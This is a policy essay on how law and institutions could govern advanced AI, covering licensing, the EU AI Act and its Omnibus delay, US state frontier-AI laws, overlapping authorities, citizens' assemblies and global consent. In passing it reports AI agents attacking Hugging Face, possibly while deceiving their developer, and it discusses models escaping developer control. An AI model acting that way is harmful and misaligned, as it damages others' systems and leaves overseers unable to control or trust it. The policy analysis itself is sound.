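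Congress could replace this discretion with a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that legislators consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. American courts would probably accept a licensing law, even though free-speech rules protect much of what people write with AI. The courts would probably also require Congress to pass such a law before officials issued licences.

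### Why some people still prefer public control

Supporters of public control can accept every criticism of the June order and still argue that private power is worse. A company can cut off a customer or change what its model will discuss, usually without having to give a reason. Protect Democracy at least got a list of the records that the government was withholding, but nobody can make a freedom of information request to OpenAI.

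Private power has also violated rights on a huge scale. Many restaurants and hotels in the American South turned Black customers away until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made them stop. State laws had required much of this segregation, as followers of Hayek can fairly point out, but many owners also practised it by choice. The freedom to try another hotel was little help to a Black traveller if that hotel refused her too, so she needed a government that would enforce her rights against the owners.

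International courts recognise this duty. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for the disappearance of a student, Manfredo Velásquez. The court ruled that a state can be liable even for a private person's crime if the state fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it. By the same reasoning, a government that knowingly let a company risk its citizens' lives could be violating their rights.

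Just Security examines how each set of rules divides power between the state and the market, and rejects the choice between them. It argues that the June order could give more power to both the White House and the largest companies, because together they would decide who gets the best AI, while smaller companies and the public would have little say. If that is right, secret discretion combines the dangers of public and private power, and people who distrust big companies have as much reason to oppose it as people who distrust the state.

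People agree more about the power to stop a dangerous model than the June dispute suggests. In its statement protesting the withdrawal, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction and courts could review it. It would also consider letting Congress overturn the decision.

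The case for public control is strongest when the state regulates AI companies. Inspectors can report a company to a court, and the court can order the company to stop. If the state owned the only advanced AI, those inspectors would be reporting their own employer. The court could still rule against the government, but it would depend on the government to carry out the ruling. Officials who wanted to ignore the ruling might be able to use machines for work that people had refused to do.

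## Which political institutions could protect people

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that people are free only where both the state is strong enough to restrain private power and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A court order does little to protect people if the government can ignore it, and the government can do little to protect them if companies can ignore its rules.

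### The narrow corridor

The idea comes from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who describe liberty as a narrow corridor between two dangerous kinds of state, which they call Leviathans after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. An "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Lebanon, one of their examples, hasn't held a census since 1932 because its religious communities share power and fear what a new count would show. A "despotic Leviathan", such as China's, can get a great deal done, but its people have no way to stop it.

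A country stays in the corridor only if state and society keep pace with each other. Bullock and colleagues cite research on industrialisation, which brought workers together in large numbers and made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democratic states adapted with social security and collective bargaining.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an AI model to score the power of state and society in Britain from 0 to 10 for each period between 1789 and 2020. The model's output for 1829 to 1838 listed the new manufacturing towns and the popular press as strengthening society. This illustrates the narrow corridor theory well but is poor evidence for it, because the model had evidently learned the answer from Acemoglu and Robinson. Its output included the fact that they use the same era as an example.

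AI could push a country out of the corridor on the despotic side by making enforcement nearly perfect. American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police rarely punish it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 regulators made the company remove it. Few people mind a car that always stops, but many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. A government with cheap AI could punish all such breaches, down to every late form and unlicensed street stall, or punish only its critics for them.

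On the other side, AI could give private groups more power than the state can handle. Bullock and colleagues describe an arms race over what governments can see. A company's agents could rearrange its ownership faster than tax inspectors could follow, and criminals could invent thousands of convincing identities. Even honest people would add to the confusion if billions of agents made deals for them.

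A government might watch every dissident and still be unable to tax or inspect a trillion-dollar AI company. Acemoglu and Robinson describe something similar as a "Paper Leviathan", a state that bullies people but can't govern well.

Better AI in government could also make the state fairer. American tax officials audit many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable systems to handle rich people's complicated returns. They recommend that people keep overseeing such systems, and that governments use privacy technology that lets officials check one fact without seeing a whole file. These suggestions are sensible, but they depend on a government choosing to restrain itself. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became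 more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. If AI ends that reliance, people will need to have secured these restraints beforehand.

### What a superintelligence would owe people

The corridor contains only people and their organisations. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) ask what humans and a superintelligence would owe each other if it joined them. They acknowledge that people dispute whether anyone can build one.

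They draw on David Hume and Immanuel Kant, whose views give very different grounds for hope. Hume thought that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. If he was right, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and care nothing for human rights. Kant derived morality from reason itself and held that rational beings must never treat one another merely as means. On his view, a superintelligence might behave better than people do.

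Nobody can settle this argument in time to rely on the answer, so institutions should assume that Hume was right. If Kant was right, the precautions would have taken some time and money, but if people relied on Kant and he was wrong, they would face a superintelligence that no court could punish.

Kant's view also raises a difficulty for human dignity, because a machine might have far more reason than a person. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience", but it gives a newborn baby and a professor equal rights, so it doesn't rank people by how well they think. The same principle would protect humans in a world with more intelligent machines, as long as the machines or their owners accepted it.

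What humans owe the machines also matters for institutions. If a superintelligence could suffer, it might deserve protection from cruelty, but that wouldn't mean it should have a vote. Children have many rights without being able to vote. Giving a vote to something that can copy itself a million times would be dangerous.

### Seven years for a law

Legislatures and courts work slowly even when they work well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before they published the law in 2024. It will take full effect in August 2028. If AI keeps improving at the doubled rate that METR measured at Anthropic, those seven years will cover as much progress as fourteen would have at the old rate. Courts can take as long. The Inter-American Court ruled on Manfredo Velásquez's disappearance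 almost seven years after it happened.

Late technical standards have caused part of the EU's delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 for detailed rules on high-risk systems. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

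*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could change society faster than its institutions can adapt. It adds that widespread job losses could cause unrest and polarisation, so legislatures might be least able to agree when change is fastest.

Governments can act much faster if they have already written the law. In 2001 the EU adopted a directive that allowed it to give temporary protection to a large number of refugees at once, then left it unused for two decades. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the member states activated it in eight days. A legislature could also decide in advance what an agency must do if, for example, a model escapes its developer's control, though legislators would still have to foresee roughly the right emergency.

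### What the existing laws require

The table compares five instruments that governments adopted between 2024 and 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main duties | When it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Countries that ratify it | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and offer remedies | In each country after ratification, once five signatories have ratified | National defence, and most research |
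| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU, including public bodies | Obey bans on certain uses, check high-risk systems, and manage the risks of the most powerful models | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | Military uses, and AI made only for scientific research |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | Licences and compulsory outside audits |
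| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Licences and compulsory outside audits |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Licences |

None of them limits how fast anyone may develop AI. They contain nothing like the waiting period in Amodei's principles, let alone the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. Some of them do slightly affect the aims of AI systems, because they require a developer to consider whether its model might escape control.

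The Council of Europe, which drafted the convention, is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, in September 2024, but a signature alone doesn't oblige a country to carry out a treaty. The convention covers AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. For other private companies, each country can apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. The convention also requires countries to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, which is the closest it comes to addressing whether to build superintelligence.

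The EU AI Act is stricter. It bans practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions. It also requires public bodies and some private companies to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect fundamental rights. But in 2026 the EU postponed this duty and others with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27 according to the law firm Cobalt.

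Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the rules on high-risk AI. The rules for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2028. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, summarises two bans that the Omnibus added. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may supply or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material.

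Three critics of the delay can agree that it didn't improve the rules, but they disagree about nearly everything else. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL expects companies to rush non-compliant systems to market before the new deadline. Companies would benefit because the law mostly exempts systems already on sale until their makers change the design significantly. In *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the rights assessments but worries that organisations will look only at privacy, because the final text lets them refer to the data protection assessments they already do. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time.

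The chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025, is more relevant to worries about superintelligence. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary code that helps them comply includes loss of control among those risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can order a model off the European market. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

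But removing a model from the market doesn't stop its developer from using it. Under the amended text (Osborne Clarke, 2026), the Act doesn't apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The most dangerous step in recursive self-improvement could happen inside an American laboratory before anyone in Europe had a product to regulate.

California's law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a developer might not have to report a similar attack unless the agents had also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

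New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have affected when models were released, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers ahead of the January start, and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

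Illinois went further in July with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. METR's finding that Anthropic had publicly understated its own acceleration makes a good case for compulsory audits. But the first audits under the law are more than a year away, and an auditor who finds a serious problem has no power to decide what should happen next.

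### Several authorities instead of one

Companies that operate in the European Union, California and New York already answer to several authorities. Devereaux sees this as an advantage and favours polycentric governance, in which independent bodies with overlapping powers govern the same activity. It lies between the market and a central plan, because each body makes rules but none controls the others.

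The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how landowners near Los Angeles protected their groundwater in the middle of the twentieth century. They were pumping so much of it that seawater was seeping in. They sued one another, negotiated cuts under a court's supervision, and paid for an official who reported how much each of them pumped. Separate public districts imported water and injected some of it along the coast to keep the sea out. The system saved much of the water supply, although nobody had designed it as a whole.

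Overlap between authorities helps because one may catch what another misses. Suppose four authorities can each block a model, and each notices half of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop about 94% of dangerous models. But they will also block more safe ones. If each wrongly rejects 5% of safe models, together they will reject about 19%.

AI authorities' mistakes would probably be correlated, since they would mostly read the same documents from the same developer. If all four missed the same models, they would do no better than one. A second authority would therefore add much more if it ran its own tests or had its own evaluators inside the company.

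*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a kind of federalism in which different parts of society check one another's power. It judges such a system by whether it is worth preserving and whether it is stable. To be stable, the system must prevent power from concentrating in one actor and absorb shocks. This standard is reasonable for most of politics, but nobody could absorb the shock of losing control of a superintelligence.

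Developers can also move their work. A company that dislikes Illinois's audits can't easily give up its American customers, but it could train a model in a country with no rules and use it only for research. The landowners near Los Angeles couldn't move their wells, and they had years to watch the water turn salty. Overlapping authorities are therefore good at finding better rules for harms that people can survive and measure, but limiting the most dangerous work requires at least one rule that applies everywhere.

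National governments can also override smaller authorities. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal law that set minimum requirements and let states demand more would preserve the overlap between federal and state authority over AI.

### Keeping builders and licensers apart

An agency that wants a technology to succeed is a poor judge of its safety. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of playing down the dangers of the reactors it promoted, and in 1974 Congress split it up. One new agency took over research and development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety.

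Governments have not separated the regulation of AI from its promotion. The Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, also has the job of promoting American business. A separate licensing agency would need its own budget and leaders whom the president couldn't dismiss for an unwelcome decision. It would also have to be free of any duty to help the country win an AI race. This independence would matter even more if the state ran a central AI project.

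Formal independence is not enough if the licensing agency lacks expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration is independent of Boeing, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face similar pressure, since developers can pay several times a government salary and only they fully understand their newest models. The agency could require developers to pay fees into a fund it controlled and use the money to hire its own specialists. It should probably also make those specialists wait before joining a company they had licensed.

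### Asking citizens directly

A citizens' assembly resembles a large jury. Organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting for age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, question them and vote on recommendations. They don't have to raise money or win elections, so a company has less to offer them than it does a politician.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to deal with abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject. They recommended much more liberal laws than most politicians had expected. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

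An assembly would suit questions about AI that experts can't answer for everyone else, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster cures. It could also help choose a model's aims. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained an experimental version on the results. The company decided how to use those results, so the participants could only advise it.

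The usual weakness of citizens' assemblies is that governments can ignore their recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he rejected some and his government diluted many others. The members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A law could require parliament to vote on an assembly's main recommendations within a fixed time, or put them to a referendum, as Ireland did with abortion. Assemblies can also be too slow. About 18 months passed between the Irish assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum, and some people think AI could take over in less time than that. A standing assembly that already understood the subject could respond within weeks.

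Bullock and colleagues discuss a faster alternative, in which each citizen has a "digital twin", an AI that learns their views and could represent them in many more decisions than they have time for. They suggest that people might reasonably accept a twin that was right 99% of the time. But in a vote of 100 million people, such twins would cast a million wrong votes. Random errors would largely cancel out, but if the twins ran on the same model and it leaned slightly to one side, the errors could decide a close vote. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people lose some of their dignity when they delegate their part in democracy to a machine. An assembly adds to the dignity of those who take part, but very few people ever do.

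### Powers that run out

If a dangerous model escaped, a government would need to act before any assembly met. An expiry date on its extra powers lets it do so without keeping them forever, because the government has to win a vote to extend them instead of its opponents having to win one to end them.

Expiry works badly if renewal is easy. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency ends within 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, but each later one needs 60%.

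A rule that government powers expire unless the legislature renews them could, if applied carelessly to AI, end a safety limit in the middle of a crisis because legislators were divided. They could avoid this by treating powers over people differently from limits on machines. The power to search private computers or issue secret orders could expire after a few weeks. A cap on the largest training runs threatens hardly anyone's privacy, so it could stay in force until an independent body found it no longer necessary.

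### Who has a right to decide

These institutions usually act for the citizens of one country, but a superintelligence could affect everyone. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that present AGI as the next stage of human history, under names such as Altman's "Intelligence Age". It argues that the people whose lives AGI will change most have no part in deciding what it should be or which risks are acceptable. It also argues that such essays make other futures hard to imagine, because a reader who believes AGI is inevitable has nothing left to decide.

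That described the debate more fairly a few years ago. Amodei, who wrote of a "compressed 21st century", now wants governments to be able to block models, and tens of thousands of people have signed the call for a prohibition. But most people in the debate are still American, and many work for the companies or used to.

In separate surveys, 64% of Americans agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. These results make it hard to claim that the public has consented to the race, but they don't show consent to a ban either, because agreeing with a statement is different from choosing a law after hearing its drawbacks. For example, a person with a fatal illness might agree that AI is moving too fast and still want a cure that a ban could delay.

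Requiring everyone's consent would not settle whether to build superintelligence, since some people will object to building it and others to forbidding it. Either choice is imposed on people who disagree, but a launch is much harder to undo than a ban. A launch should therefore require broader agreement, as it does under the statement's two conditions.

People outside the leading AI countries have even less say. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. Only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two countries where most of the leading developers are.

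Poorer countries could gain a great deal from AGI. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) lists expert knowledge for everyone, automated science and better healthcare as possible benefits, which might let the Global South skip some of the usual stages of development. But it points out that even very capable systems depend on infrastructure, governments and geography. A model can diagnose malaria on a nurse's phone for almost nothing, but the patient still needs drugs and a road to bring them in on. A country that lacks these would bear the full risk of a catastrophe and might receive only a small part of the benefits, so it has a strong claim to be heard on whether the risk is worth taking.

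International law gives some support to that claim. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another state. A government whose citizens were harmed by an American or Chinese AI could make a similar argument. But Canada had agreed to submit the dispute to the tribunal, and the ruling came after the damage.

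The UN gives countries a place to speak before a singularity. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every country, but neither can stop a developer. Countries have more influence when they control something developers need. The EU has few frontier developers, but it can set rules for foreign ones because they want its customers. Groups of smaller countries could also bargain by agreeing on common conditions for selling AI in their markets or building data centres on their land. A country with few customers and little electricity to offer would still depend on the others to speak for it.
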